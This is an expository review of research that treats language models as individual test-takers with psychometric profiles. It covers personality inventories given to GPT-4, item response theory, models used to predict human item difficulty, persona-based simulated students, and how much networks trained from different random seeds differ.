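# Treating language models as individuals with psychometric profiles: the evidence and the objections

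## What it means to treat a language model as an individual

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Since the early 2020s, researchers have been giving these programs tests that psychologists wrote for people, such as personality inventories, values surveys, intelligence tests, and screening forms for anxiety and depression. They score the answers by the published rules and describe the model by its scores, as a psychologist might describe a client. The methods come from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures attributes nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or introversion.

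Barua, Brase and colleagues (2024) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *On the Psychology of GPT-4*. They gave the model each test as a text file, much as a person would get it on paper, and their subtitle describes it as "moderately anxious, slightly masculine, honest, and humble." "Moderately anxious" comes from the Beck Anxiety Inventory, which adds up symptoms of anxiety. A total between 22 and 35 counts as moderate, and GPT-4 averaged between 22 and 30, depending on the settings. "Slightly masculine" comes from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, on which respondents rate how often adjectives such as "dominant" apply to them. GPT-4's masculine average exceeded its feminine one by half a point or less on a difference scale from −6 to +6, and so small a gap is usually labeled androgynous. "Honest and humble" comes from one scale of the HEXACO, a 100-item personality inventory. GPT-4 averaged above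 4 out of 5 on that scale, while people usually score between 3 and 3.5.

GPT-4 often replied that as an AI it had no feelings to report, so the researchers allowed up to 50 attempts at each setting to collect five complete sets of answers. For the HEXACO, one setting produced only one usable set in 50 attempts.

Anyone who reads those scores as a description of GPT-4 assumes that the same respondent gives all the answers, across a hundred items and repeated sessions. They also assume that the answers describe that respondent, and not just the sort of reply that OpenAI rewarded in training, and that the human cut-offs still apply, so that 30 points means moderate anxiety in a model too. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) singles out consistent responding as an assumption central to human testing that researchers have to check in models. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026),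 in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, note that psychologists designed these scales for people with bodies, feelings, a remembered life and a place in society. They point out that a model's score may reflect a stable tendency, but it may also reflect the wording of the prompt, a habit of refusing, or uncertainty about whether the question applies to a machine.

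Barua and colleagues regard their tests as measuring the personality that a human user perceives, and leave open whether GPT-4 has a personality. Such caution is common in the field, but so is describing models with personality adjectives. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 11 inventories in Russian to 22 models. They explained that "psychological profile" is only shorthand for patterns in questionnaire answers, then described the models as melancholic, choleric or phlegmatic. Readers who skip the section on terminology may take these labels literally.

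### How a language model comes to be

To say what the respondent is, one has to know roughly how developers make it. A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(next token | text so far) = f(text so far; θ)

Here f is a neural network, a very large mathematical function, and θ stands for its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. For readers from psychology, the systematic review *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) compares the network to a complex system of nonlinear regression equations.

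Developers set the weights in two phases. In the first, pre-training, the weights start out random. For each stretch of text in an enormous collection of books, articles and websites, a training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The order of the texts is also random, and a number called the random seed determines both the order and the starting weights. Two runs that differ only in the seed end with different weights.

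Pre-training produces a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on smaller sets of example answers and on human judgements of which answers are better. Most public models have gone through both phases, and most psychometric studies test such models.

A "trained model" is one fixed set of weights produced by one course of training. It is the usual candidate for "the individual" in this research, though some would rather count the persona (a character that the model adopts in its text), the single conversation, or the whole range of characters that a model can play. A product name is less specific, because a company can keep the name while replacing the weights or adding a system prompt (standing instructions that users never see). Providers update their models often,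 so Shao and colleagues recorded the exact identifier of every model they tested.

A model with fixed weights can give different answers to the same question, because the network supplies only probabilities and the software around it picks each token, usually by a random draw. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less probable tokens. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model is asked to rate a statement from 1 to 5 and gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4. At temperature 1, it will answer "4" 60% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the share rises to about 69%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so in principle the answer is always "4". Someone who runs a test thirty times at temperature 0 will therefore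 find perfect agreement between the runs, but won't be able to tell from them how probable "5" was.

The prompt also affects a model's answers, because the text so far is an input to the model. An instruction to answer as a shy accountant changes the probabilities without changing the weights. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) therefore advise researchers to treat a questionnaire result as a property of a model under a particular system prompt, not of the model in general.

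### Items, traits and scores

An item is a single question, statement or task in a test, given to a model as a few lines of text. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gave each item to each model 30 times. For personality items, the model was instructed to read a statement and "rate how well it describes you" with a whole number from 1 to 5, in a machine-readable format. The instruction included a note that there are no correct answers.

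A single answer is weak evidence about a respondent, so test writers combine many items into a scale and often use several scales. The pattern of a respondent's scores across these scales is its response profile. *Who is ChatGPT?* (2023) printed these profiles side by side, with a column for each model and a last column for a human crowd.

Psychologists explain the profile by positing latent traits, which are unobserved attributes, such as extraversion or reasoning ability, that they infer from the responses. A trait is lasting, unlike a state such as a bad mood on the day of the test, and it is supposed to help cause the responses. Ye and colleagues contrast this approach with AI benchmarks, the standard task collections developers use to rank models. Benchmark builders treat the questions as a sample of the tasks that matter and take the average score as the result, whereas psychometricians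 treat the answers as effects of underlying traits and try to identify those traits. To do this, they use factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions behind many correlated scores, and item response theory, which estimates the chance of a given response from the respondent's trait level and the properties of the item.

Two standards govern the inference. Reliability is the degree to which scores are repeatable or items agree with one another. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. The two come apart because of response bias, a tendency to answer in one direction whatever the item says. A score is then a sum of three parts:

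score = L + B + E

L is the contribution of the latent trait, B that of response bias, and E is random error, different on each occasion. If the error is independent of the rest, the reliability of the scores across a group of respondents is the share of their variance that is not error:

reliability = Var(L + B) / Var(L + B + E)

The numerator includes the bias as well as the trait, so a test that measures only bias can have a reliability close to 1. In the following example, which uses invented figures, three trained models each take an extraversion questionnaire three times, on a scale from 1 to 5. They also rate a set of statements unrelated to extraversion. Human judges who have not seen the scores rate how outgoing each model is in ordinary conversation.

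| Trained model | Extraversion, first run | Second run | Third run | Average agreement with unrelated statements | Judges' rating in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| B | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| C | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

The questionnaire scores have a reliability above 0.99, because they hardly change from run to run while the models differ from one another by more than a point. But each model's extraversion score is almost the same as its average agreement with statements about other things, and the judges find model A, the top scorer, the least outgoing of the three. The questionnaire measured how readily each model agrees. Extra runs would not have exposed this, since they average out the run-to-run variation (E) and leave the tendency to agree (B) unchanged. Checking that the items agree with one another would not have exposed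 it either, because a respondent that agrees with everything also answers the items consistently.

Test writers can partly guard against a tendency to agree with items regardless of their content by including reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates a low level of the trait. Comparing models with people also requires measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to its trait in the same way in both populations. Such comparisons need norms too. "Moderately anxious" has a meaning for a person because psychologists know how a large group of people scored. Ye and colleagues note that nobody has defined the corresponding reference group for models, and that the models that could form one change quickly.

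When testing people, psychologists assume that traits are fairly stable, so they count inconsistent scores against the test. Ye and colleagues observe that with a language model, the test may be flawed, but the model's behavior may also vary with the prompt and random sampling, so researchers cannot identify the cause from a low reliability figure alone.

### Four claims about a model

A researcher who publishes a model's profile may be making any of four claims. In rising order of strength they are:

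1. The model is distinguishable: someone can tell it from other models by its answers.
2. Its answers are repeatable: the same test gives about the same result next time.
3. It has a trait: its scores differ from those of other models because of a lasting attribute of the kind that the test names.
4. It is an individual in the sense that persons are: a single bearer keeps its traits together across situations and over time.

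Evidence for one of these does not establish the next. Two models can be easy to tell apart even if their individual answers are barely repeatable. Suppose both answer yes-or-no questions at random, the first saying "yes" with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. A judge who sees 100 answers from one of them and goes by the majority will name the right model about 98% of the time. Yet if someone asks the first model the same question twice, the two answers will match only 52% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Its totals over 100 questions are much steadier, so anyone claiming repeatability has to specify what repeats. Conversely, two models that answered "3" to every item would be perfectly repeatable but impossible to tell apart.

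In the invented table, the inference from repeatability to a trait fails. To make that inference, a researcher needs evidence from outside the questionnaire. Hagendorff and colleagues recommend psychology's tradition of controlled experiments over self-report for this purpose. The experimenter designs a task on which a system with some attribute would behave differently from one without it, then looks hard for other explanations of the result. They add that the absence of a behaviour is weaker evidence of a missing attribute than it seems, because people who can do arithmetic also make mistakes.

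Even a well-supported trait would leave the last claim open. A newspaper can have a political leaning that researchers measure year after year and that predicts which candidates it endorses, but the newspaper is not an individual in the way its editor is. A person has one body and one continuous memory. The weights of one trained model can serve many conversations at once, and nothing passes from one conversation to another unless a developer has added some form of memory. Psychometric scores cannot determine whether this rules out individuality, because that depends on what one thinks the word requires.

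Most researchers in the field would accept the first two claims and reject the fourth. Shao and colleagues set aside human-like personality and ask whether standard instruments elicit reproducible, model-specific profiles. Ye and colleagues define a "construct" in a model as a systematic pattern of responses, without assuming an underlying psychological state. The language around the third claim is less precise. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) assume that models acquire psychological traits, "metaphorically speaking", from their training text. They propose to reveal these traits with questionnaires, and expect the traits to influence what the models do in practical use. Purely metaphorical traits could not have that influence, so the programme can work only if some version of the third claim is literally true.

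### From mental tests to machine psychology

For most of the tests' long history, the respondents were people. Francis Galton, whom Darwin's work had interested in how members of a species differ, began to measure such differences in the second half of the nineteenth century. James McKeen Cattell extended the work and coined the term "mental test". In France, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built an early intelligence test, which Stanford's Lewis Terman adapted for American use. Personality inventories followed. This line of work, known as differential psychology, studies populations of many separate people, and each person's score has meaning by comparison with the others.

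Computer scientists took an early interest in mental tests. According to Ye and colleagues, this began with a program that Evans wrote in 1964 to solve parts of intelligence tests. In 2003 Bringsjord and Schimanski gave the name "psychometric AI" to the effort to build systems that would excel on all established tests of mental ability, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill. These researchers used the tests as engineering goals rather than to find out what a program was like.

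That question arose with systems whose builders had not specified their behaviour in detail. In 2019 Rahwan and colleagues called for a study of "machine behaviour" that would observe AI systems as zoologists observe animals. *MacBehaviour* (2024), which presents a software package for running psychological experiments on language models, links that call to the later use of methods from psychology. Hagendorff and colleagues named this work "machine psychology". They distinguished it from benchmarking, which compares and improves performance, and from interpretability research, which looks inside the network. Pellert and colleagues used "AI psychometrics" more narrowly, for giving models standard inventories. The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) had enough material to give the GPT series its own entry, with findings on its personality, emotional intelligence, attachment and gender role.

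The review by Ye and colleagues shows how widely the practice has spread. It covers four kinds of personality construct (traits, values, morality, and attitudes and opinions) and four kinds of cognitive construct (biases in judgement, social abilities, language, and learning and reasoning). For personality alone, it tabulates fifteen theories and inventories, from the Big Five traits to a German election survey. Many researchers still use fixed questions with fixed answer options, but others score free conversation or observe the model's behaviour in a simulated situation. Some write new items, or have a model write them, partly because of data contamination, since the published inventories are probably in the model's training data. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) lists contamination and the models' lack of lived experience among its cautions for the field.

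### Why researchers want the profiles

Behavioural tests appeal partly for practical reasons. They need no access to the weights, so academics can apply them to commercial models whose makers disclose little. Hagendorff and colleagues add that behaviour is what users encounter, and that it is often too complex to predict from what is currently known about a network's internals. Beyond these practical advantages, people want profiles for different reasons, which require different claims.

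*coTherapist* (2026) applies a Big Five questionnaire, the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator and part of a clinical inventory to variants of a small language model meant to support mental health professionals, to see what tendencies each training strategy produced. The paper concedes that an AI "cannot truly have a personality", but conjectures that its model might score higher on agreeableness than the nearest rival, and that this could help explain why it counsels better. That explanation depends on the third claim, because if the agreeableness score reflects only a readiness to agree with questionnaire items, it explains nothing about counselling.

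People who evaluate models for safety can use profiles to audit them, giving each new version the same battery of tests and looking for changes. Shao and colleagues recommend profiles for this purpose, which requires only that they be repeatable and distinguishable. A more ambitious use is to learn from a questionnaire how a model will handle a dangerous request or a conflict of values, which requires scores that predict conduct outside the test. Fedorinina and colleagues worry that models that have absorbed anxious or hostile ways of writing from their training text may affect the people who talk to them every day, and suggest that profiles could one day help to match users with models. Ye and colleagues warn that talk of a model's personality can encourage unwarranted trust and emotional attachment, especially in healthcare, education and counselling.

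Social scientists study language models to learn about people. Training text contains what Pellert and colleagues call "sediments" of the personalities, values and beliefs of the many people who wrote it, so a model's answers may be a way to study those people. Some researchers also hope that models can supplement human participants, who are slow and expensive to recruit. They can have one model play many characters, or give the same test to many trained models and treat each model as one respondent in a sample.

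## Trained models as stand-ins for human test-takers

Test developers have to try out a new test on people, commonly hundreds or thousands of them, to find items that are too easy, too hard or badly worded. In *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?*, Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could stand in for these respondents. Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues (2022) presented the same data to an audience of psychometricians in *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models*. Both papers treat each trained model as "effectively being a different 'individual'", one that might have "a radically different cognitive profile" from the rest.

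### 240 models and 27 people

They needed many respondents because an item's statistics describe how a group performed on it. The simplest measure of difficulty is the share of respondents who answer correctly, which for a single respondent can only be 0 or 1. The respondents also have to differ. If they all pass two items, nobody can tell which is harder, and adding more respondents of the same kind won't help.

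Laverghetta and colleagues varied the architecture, size and training of their models. They took ten transformers (the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models), among them BERT and RoBERTa, mostly in a smaller and a larger size. They added LSTMs, an older type of network, for comparison. Fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of a task, used one of four combinations of three public datasets. Some models went through both pre-training and fine-tuning, some through only one, and some through neither, so their weights were still random. The researchers also pre-trained one BERT model themselves and tested it at several stages. This gave them 240 "individuals", 183 transformers and 57 LSTMs, some of which were the same network at different stages of training.

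The test came from the diagnostic part of GLUE, a set of language benchmarks. Each item consists of two sentences, and the respondent must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the answer for "The cat sat on the mat" and "The cat did not sit on the mat" is "contradiction". The researchers chose seven categories of items because training had improved the models' scores on them.

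The researchers recruited human test-takers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them 15 items from each category. Careless workers are a known problem there, but excluding everyone with a low score would also have removed people who were trying, and with them much of the variation that separates hard items from easy ones. The researchers therefore asked for a written reason for every answer and kept some low scorers whose reasons made sense, though they rejected anyone who scored below 40%. After this screening, 27 people remained.

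### Item response theory

The share of correct answers depends on who took the test, since an item looks harder when weaker respondents try it. Item response theory separates the two influences by giving the respondent and the item their own numbers:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P(correct) is the probability that the respondent gets the item right, and exp is the exponential function. θ is the respondent's ability, and is unrelated to the θ that stood for a network's weights in the formula for predicting tokens. The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale as ability, and a respondent whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of success. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply that chance rises as ability passes the difficulty.

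A respondent with θ = 1 has about a 73% chance of passing an item with a = 1 and b = 0, because θ − b is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73. If the difficulty b is 2 instead, θ − b is −1, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the chance falls to 1/3.72, or about 27%. For more discriminating items with a = 2, the two chances would be about 88% and 12%. The scale is measured in units called logits, and when a = 1, each extra logit of difficulty divides the odds of a correct answer by about 2.72.

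A fuller version of the formula adds a parameter c for lucky guesses:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With three answer options and random guessing, c would be one third, and the chance of passing the harder item would rise from 27% to 51%. Laverghetta and colleagues had three-option items but used the simplest version of the model, the Rasch model, which sets c to zero and gives all items the same discrimination.

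Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a researcher estimates them from a table of right and wrong answers, with one row per respondent and one column per item. Software searches for the values that make this table most probable. The table needs wrong answers as well as right ones. If every respondent passes an item, lowering its estimated difficulty always improves the fit, so the estimate falls without limit. Good estimates can also take thousands of respondents, a criticism of item response theory that Laverghetta and colleagues acknowledged.

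The method gives each respondent a single number, θ, which makes it poorly suited to studying profiles. Suppose two models take a test made up of the two items above, with difficulties 0 and 2. Model A passes only the easy item, and model B passes only the hard one. Both get θ = 1, the ability at which the expected number of correct answers (0.73 + 0.27) equals the one that each of them got. Model B's result is about seven times less probable than model A's, but that ratio is the same at every level of ability, so it does not change the estimate.

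The same holds for longer tests. In a Rasch model, the estimate of θ depends only on how many items the respondent got right. If the items differ in discrimination, it depends on a weighted count, which is still a single number. A language model that handles negation well but knows little about the world can therefore get the same θ as one that handles negation badly but knows a lot. Researchers can check afterwards for answers that don't fit the Rasch model, or fit a version with several abilities per respondent. A single θ would lose little information if one general factor accounted for most of the differences between language models, but researchers can't tell from θ alone whether one does.

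### How well the models predicted people's results

For each category, Laverghetta and colleagues correlated the items' difficulty for people with their difficulty for models. Most of the table below gives Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the items by difficulty. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last column gives Pearson correlations, which also reflect how far apart the items are in difficulty.

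| Category | Transformers, share correct | LSTMs, share correct | Random guessing, share correct | Transformers, Rasch difficulty (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional structure ("and", "or", "if") | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Prepositional phrases | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| World knowledge | 0.79 | 0.46 | −0.25 | 0.52 |
| Lexical entailment (a dog is an animal) | 0.62 | 0.17 | −0.22 | 0.88 |
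| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 0.57 | −0.22 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Richer logical structure (time, numbers) | 0.28 | −0.03 | −0.37 | 0.16 |
| Morphological negation | −0.28 | 0.27 | −0.14 | 0.08 |

In five of the seven categories the transformers ordered the items much as people did, and two of the correlations are very high. But each correlation is based on only 15 items, so it has to reach about 0.5 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Random guessing produced 0.42 on prepositional phrases. The correlations also depend on the statistic used. When everyone answers every item, a Rasch model puts the items in the same order as the share of correct answers, so the drop from 0.86 to 0.48 for prepositional phrases must come from the distances between items. On the measure that gave 0.48, the LSTMs did better than the transformers in two categories, with 0.69 on prepositional phrases and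 0.59 on world knowledge.

For morphological negation, the models' predictions failed on every measure. People got over 90% of those items right, so there was little variation in difficulty to predict, while the models averaged 55%. In 2021 Laverghetta and colleagues concluded that transformers predict human item statistics well in some categories and poorly in others. The 2022 abstract goes further and suggests that models could supply humanlike data without extensive human trials, but the results had not changed and fit the 2021 conclusion better.

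### From item difficulty to profiles

Even perfect agreement between models and people on item difficulty would be weak evidence that the individual models resemble people. If a thousand programs answered each item at random, with a chance of success equal to the share of people who pass it, together they would reproduce the human difficulties almost exactly. But their scores would differ only by chance, and none of the programs would have a psychometric profile.

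Correlations between items would distinguish these random programs from people. A person who passes one logic item is more likely to pass the next, and someone who passes a good item tends to have a high total score. Neither would be true of the random programs, apart from a trivial correlation between an item and a total that includes it. Correlations between items are therefore better evidence of a humanlike profile, but Laverghetta and colleagues had much less success with them. They grouped the items that respondents tended to pass or fail together and compared the groups found in models with those found in people. The agreement was modest, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.51 for transformers. The models did no better than random guessing at predicting how strongly each item correlates with the total score, and they failed to predict the average correlation between items.

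The sample also mixes respondents that have random weights with others that are fully trained, so an item's difficulty partly reflects how much training a network needs to pass it. This may well parallel what people find hard, but people who take a reasoning test don't range from untrained to fully trained. The 2021 paper's breakdown by architecture is the closest the analysis comes to a profile. RoBERTa models as a group came much closer to people on morphological negation than other transformers did, while most architectures stayed near the average. This is some evidence that groups of models differ, but it doesn't establish that each of the 240 models has a cognitive profile in the sense that a person does.

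### Populations made from one model

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, also wanted many respondents, but for a different reason. Researchers had been reporting humanlike effects after testing only one model, and it is impossible to tell from one subject whether its behaviour is typical or a fluke. Fewer than a third of the studies the team reviewed reported significance levels.

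They wanted a separate population for each kind of model, rather than a mixed sample like Laverghetta's, because an effect may exist in one kind and not in another. They could have trained a network many times from different random seeds, but they considered this too expensive. Instead they made 50 copies of one trained model and switched off a different random selection of units in each, at a rate of 10%. Each copy kept the same selection for the whole experiment. This technique, Monte Carlo dropout, is normally used to estimate a network's uncertainty.

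These copies therefore share one course of training. They are closer to one person tested under fifty slight impairments than to fifty people, and Roberts and colleagues do not claim that the copies vary as a group of humans would.

Their first experiment concerned typicality. People agree that a sparrow is a more typical bird than a penguin, and they think of typical members of a category faster. The researchers gave nine models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and relatives) prompts that named an item, and measured the probability each model assigned to the item's category. In nearly every category, more typical items produced higher probabilities. For categories that were common in the training text, typicality accounted for 10% to 25% of the variation in almost all the populations. The correlation across all categories was higher in the intact models than in their populations, so Roberts and colleagues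 concluded that testing single models overstates the effect.

The effect may be weaker in the copies simply because dropout damaged them. Switching off units weakens whatever a network has learned, and at dropout rates above 50% all the correlations vanished. Also, in the typicality experiment, the copies' outputs did not differ significantly from the original's for three of the nine models.

The second experiment tested structural priming, the tendency to prefer a sentence structure one has just heard. Earlier researchers had reported the effect in language models. Roberts and colleagues compared the probability models gave a sentence on its own, after a sentence with the same structure, and after a sentence with the same meaning but a different structure. In BERT and the original GPT, a preceding sentence with the same structure did not make the sentence more probable. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa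 it did, but a sentence with a different structure raised the probability 93% to 98% as much. Any related sentence seems to have this effect in these models. Roberts and colleagues recorded no priming in seven models and a marginal effect in the two versions of RoBERTa.

This correction is useful, but most of it came from the comparison with the wrong structure, which a researcher could run on one intact model. Their broader claim that single models exaggerate humanlike effects therefore rests mainly on the typicality result.

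### Are the same items hard for current models?

The models of 2021 got enough items wrong to be usable as test-takers, but newer models get far fewer wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, treated 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, as a class of students, fitted a Rasch model to their answers and compared the resulting item difficulties with those from real examinees. The rank correlation was 0.13 for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), about 0.3 for two tests of reading and language, and 0.39 for the mathematics part of the SAT, a college admission test.

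The cause is largely that nearly every model passes many of the items. More than 90% of the models solved 70% of the third of medical items that people found hardest. There were almost no items that people found easy and most models failed. A model has to fail enough items for its failures to reveal a pattern of strengths and weaknesses, so a strong model's profile on tests like these would be almost flat.

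A possible remedy is to measure a model's confidence instead of whether it is right. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) used the probability that each of 18 models assigned to the correct option. The items came from American school tests in reading, history and economics, and from Cambridge reading tests for learners of English. They adjusted the temperature to bring each model's spread of answers as close as possible to people's, using the same items they then analysed, so their results are a best case. On the easiest Cambridge tests, the correlation between the probability of the correct option and the share of people who chose it ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. Elsewhere it was mostly weak, and on some history items for fourth-graders it was negative, meaning that models were more confident in the correct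 answer on items that children found harder.

Säuberli and colleagues also looked at wrong answers, which give more information than a score about how a respondent thinks. With few exceptions, the models predicted people's choices no better than a simple baseline that treated all the wrong options as equally attractive. The models also resembled one another far more than they resembled people. Similarly, when Li and colleagues asked models to estimate question difficulty, the stronger models converged on estimates that differed from the human results. Adding more such models to a sample makes the average more stable but no closer to human results.

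The most recent results on medical items are somewhat better. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026), 13 models with publicly available weights answered items from the USMLE and the licensing exam for physician assistants. The best correlation between a model's confidence in the right answer and the item's difficulty for humans was 0.33 on the USMLE and 0.39 on the physician assistant exam. With right-or-wrong scores instead of confidence, the correlation was at most 0.27 on either exam.

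Asking a model which of two items examinees would find harder worked better than having it take the test. Xiong and colleagues got correlations of 0.42 and 0.44 using thousands of such comparisons and the best judge among six models. Adding the test-taking data to a prediction based on these judgements brought gains too small to distinguish from chance. Claude Opus 5 reached 0.44 and 0.49 just by rating each item.

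An experienced teacher can predict which questions a class will get wrong, even when the teacher finds them easy. The same seems to be true of models, which further weakens the inference from predicting human difficulty to sharing a human profile. In Li and colleagues' data, a model's difficulty estimates barely predicted its own mistakes. Given one item it had failed and one it had passed, it rated the failed one as harder about 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Greater ability does not reliably improve the estimates either. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 gave the best predictions on a large reading and writing test, while the newer GPT 5.4 tended to rate items as easier than they were.

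### One model playing many students

Strong models may be too accurate to stand in for students, and simple instructions to perform worse have little effect. When Li and colleagues told models to answer as a weak student, accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point.

More detailed role-play has done better. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated classrooms of up to 300 students by prompting a model to answer 631 school mathematics items as students at four described levels of skill. They compared the share of simulated students who answered each item correctly with American national results. A combination of three models from Google's Gemma family reached correlations of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for grades 4, 8 and 12. Models that were better at mathematics were generally worse at simulating students. Gemma 2 27B answered 74% of the items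 correctly outside the role-play, and its simulated twelfth-grade results had a correlation of 0.78 with the real ones. Llama 3.3 70B answered 92% correctly, but its simulations were relatively poor.

The simulated pupils often made different mistakes from real ones. Their most popular wrong answer matched that of real pupils on only 31% to 47% of items, compared with 20% to 25% expected by chance. Acquaye and colleagues conclude that their method predicts whether pupils will answer incorrectly but is not yet a good model of the mistakes they make.

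In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a profile into the prompt, describing what an imaginary child could and could not do. Their test, which 536 schoolchildren had taken decades earlier, had 15 items on subtracting fractions. It draws on five skills, such as borrowing from the whole number, so there are 32 possible combinations of skills that a child has or lacks. Without a profile, 536 runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different patterns of right and wrong answers, and 64% of the runs got every item right. With a profile in each prompt, the runs produced 133 patterns, compared with 267 from the children.

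Predictions of difficulty improved as well. For Gemini 3.0 Flash in its reasoning mode, the rank correlation with the children's results rose from 0.24 to 0.86 with randomly chosen profiles, and to 0.90 when each profile was as common as it was among the real children. But three of the eight model configurations stayed at around 0.5 even with this realistic mix of profiles, and the evidence comes from a single short test.

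For the question of individuality, it matters most that the researchers wrote the profile. The same trained model then simulated one child who could borrow from the whole number and another who could not. If these simulated pupils have cognitive profiles, the profiles belong to the personas. A set of weights that can play all 32 personas cannot be identified with any one of them. Its default behaviour is nearly uniform success, which does not look like any of the weaker personas.

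Personas also answer more regularly than people do. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a language model answered 14 questionnaire items while playing many assigned personas, and the researchers scored the answers on a Rasch scale set up with human data. On 12 items, the answers had roughly half as much scatter around their expected values as the scale predicts. When the researchers ran 200 of the personas repeatedly, each persona's answers varied about a third as much as the scale implies. The other two items, on scanning for malware, were 1.8 logits harder relative to the rest than they were for people, which divides the odds of a higher answer by about six.

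These findings are already of some use to test developers. Säuberli et al. advise against piloting a test on models that haven't been specially prepared. Acquaye et al. and Zhou et al. recommend using simulated students as a cheap first screen, followed by trials on people.

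## How much do models differ when only the random seed changes?

Laverghetta and colleagues treated 240 trained models as separate individuals, but those models also differed in architecture, size and training data. A cleaner test is to train one design twice on the same data and change only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Any differences between the two models then come from their separate training runs. Large and lasting differences would support calling each trained model an individual, whereas small ones would mean that any model with the same design and training data has much the same profile.

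### Ten image classifiers with different starting weights

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten networks to sort small photographs into ten categories, such as cats, dogs and trucks. The networks saw the same images in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. All ten ended with nearly the same accuracy, between 84.4% and 85.9%.

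The researchers wanted to know whether the networks also processed the images in the same way internally. They couldn't compare them unit by unit, because a unit in one network may have no counterpart in another. Instead they used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares distances:

1. Show each network the same 1,000 test images and record the pattern of activity that each image produces in each layer.
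2. For every pair of images, compute how different the two patterns are (one minus their correlation). This gives 499,500 distances per layer.
3. Correlate one network's distances with another's and square the result, which gives the share of variance that the two networks have in common.

A share of 100% would mean that the similarities between images follow exactly the same pattern in two networks. Networks trained from different starting weights were very similar in the first layer, but the share fell with depth and reached 44% in the last layer. The share was about as low when the researchers trained networks on entirely separate photographs of the same ten categories.

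The 44% is the most striking of several figures. A second design kept 71% in common, and a larger network trained on bigger photographs never fell below 62%. Using straight-line (Euclidean) distance instead raises the 44% to 74%. All the designs and measures still showed a considerable drop.

The networks differed mostly in how they represented individual images. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activity patterns within each category and compared only the ten averages, the networks shared 88% of the variance. The distances from cats to dogs or trucks were fairly similar across networks, but which cat photographs resembled one another was not. This is probably because training rewards a network only for naming the right category and doesn't constrain how it arranges the images within that category. The networks were most alike after their first pass through the data and became less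 alike as their accuracy rose.

Mehrer and colleagues conclude that neuroscientists who use such networks as models of the brain should treat them "similarly to experimental participants" and test several at a time. This advice about sampling holds whether or not any of the networks has something like a trait.

### Do some seeds produce better networks?

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, used the same collection of photographs to test whether some seeds are better than others. Jordan trained 60,000 networks for each of four durations, the longest being 64 passes through the training images. After 64 passes the average accuracy was 94.42%, but some seeds produced networks that scored above 95%, with about a tenth fewer errors than average. A reader might naturally call these networks the more able individuals.

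Psychologists have a standard check for such a claim, called split-half reliability. They divide a test into two halves, for instance the odd and the even items, and correlate the respondents' scores on one half with their scores on the other. If the test measures a lasting ability, people who do well on one half should do well on the other. Because a half test is noisier than a whole one, they then correct the correlation r with the Spearman–Brown formula:

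reliability of the full test = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.5 between the halves, for example, implies a reliability of 0.67 for the full test.

Jordan split the 10,000 test images into odd- and even-numbered halves. Among networks trained for 64 passes, the one that scored highest on the first half did no better than average on the second. The top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 percentage points, so their higher scores on the first half came from luck with those particular images.

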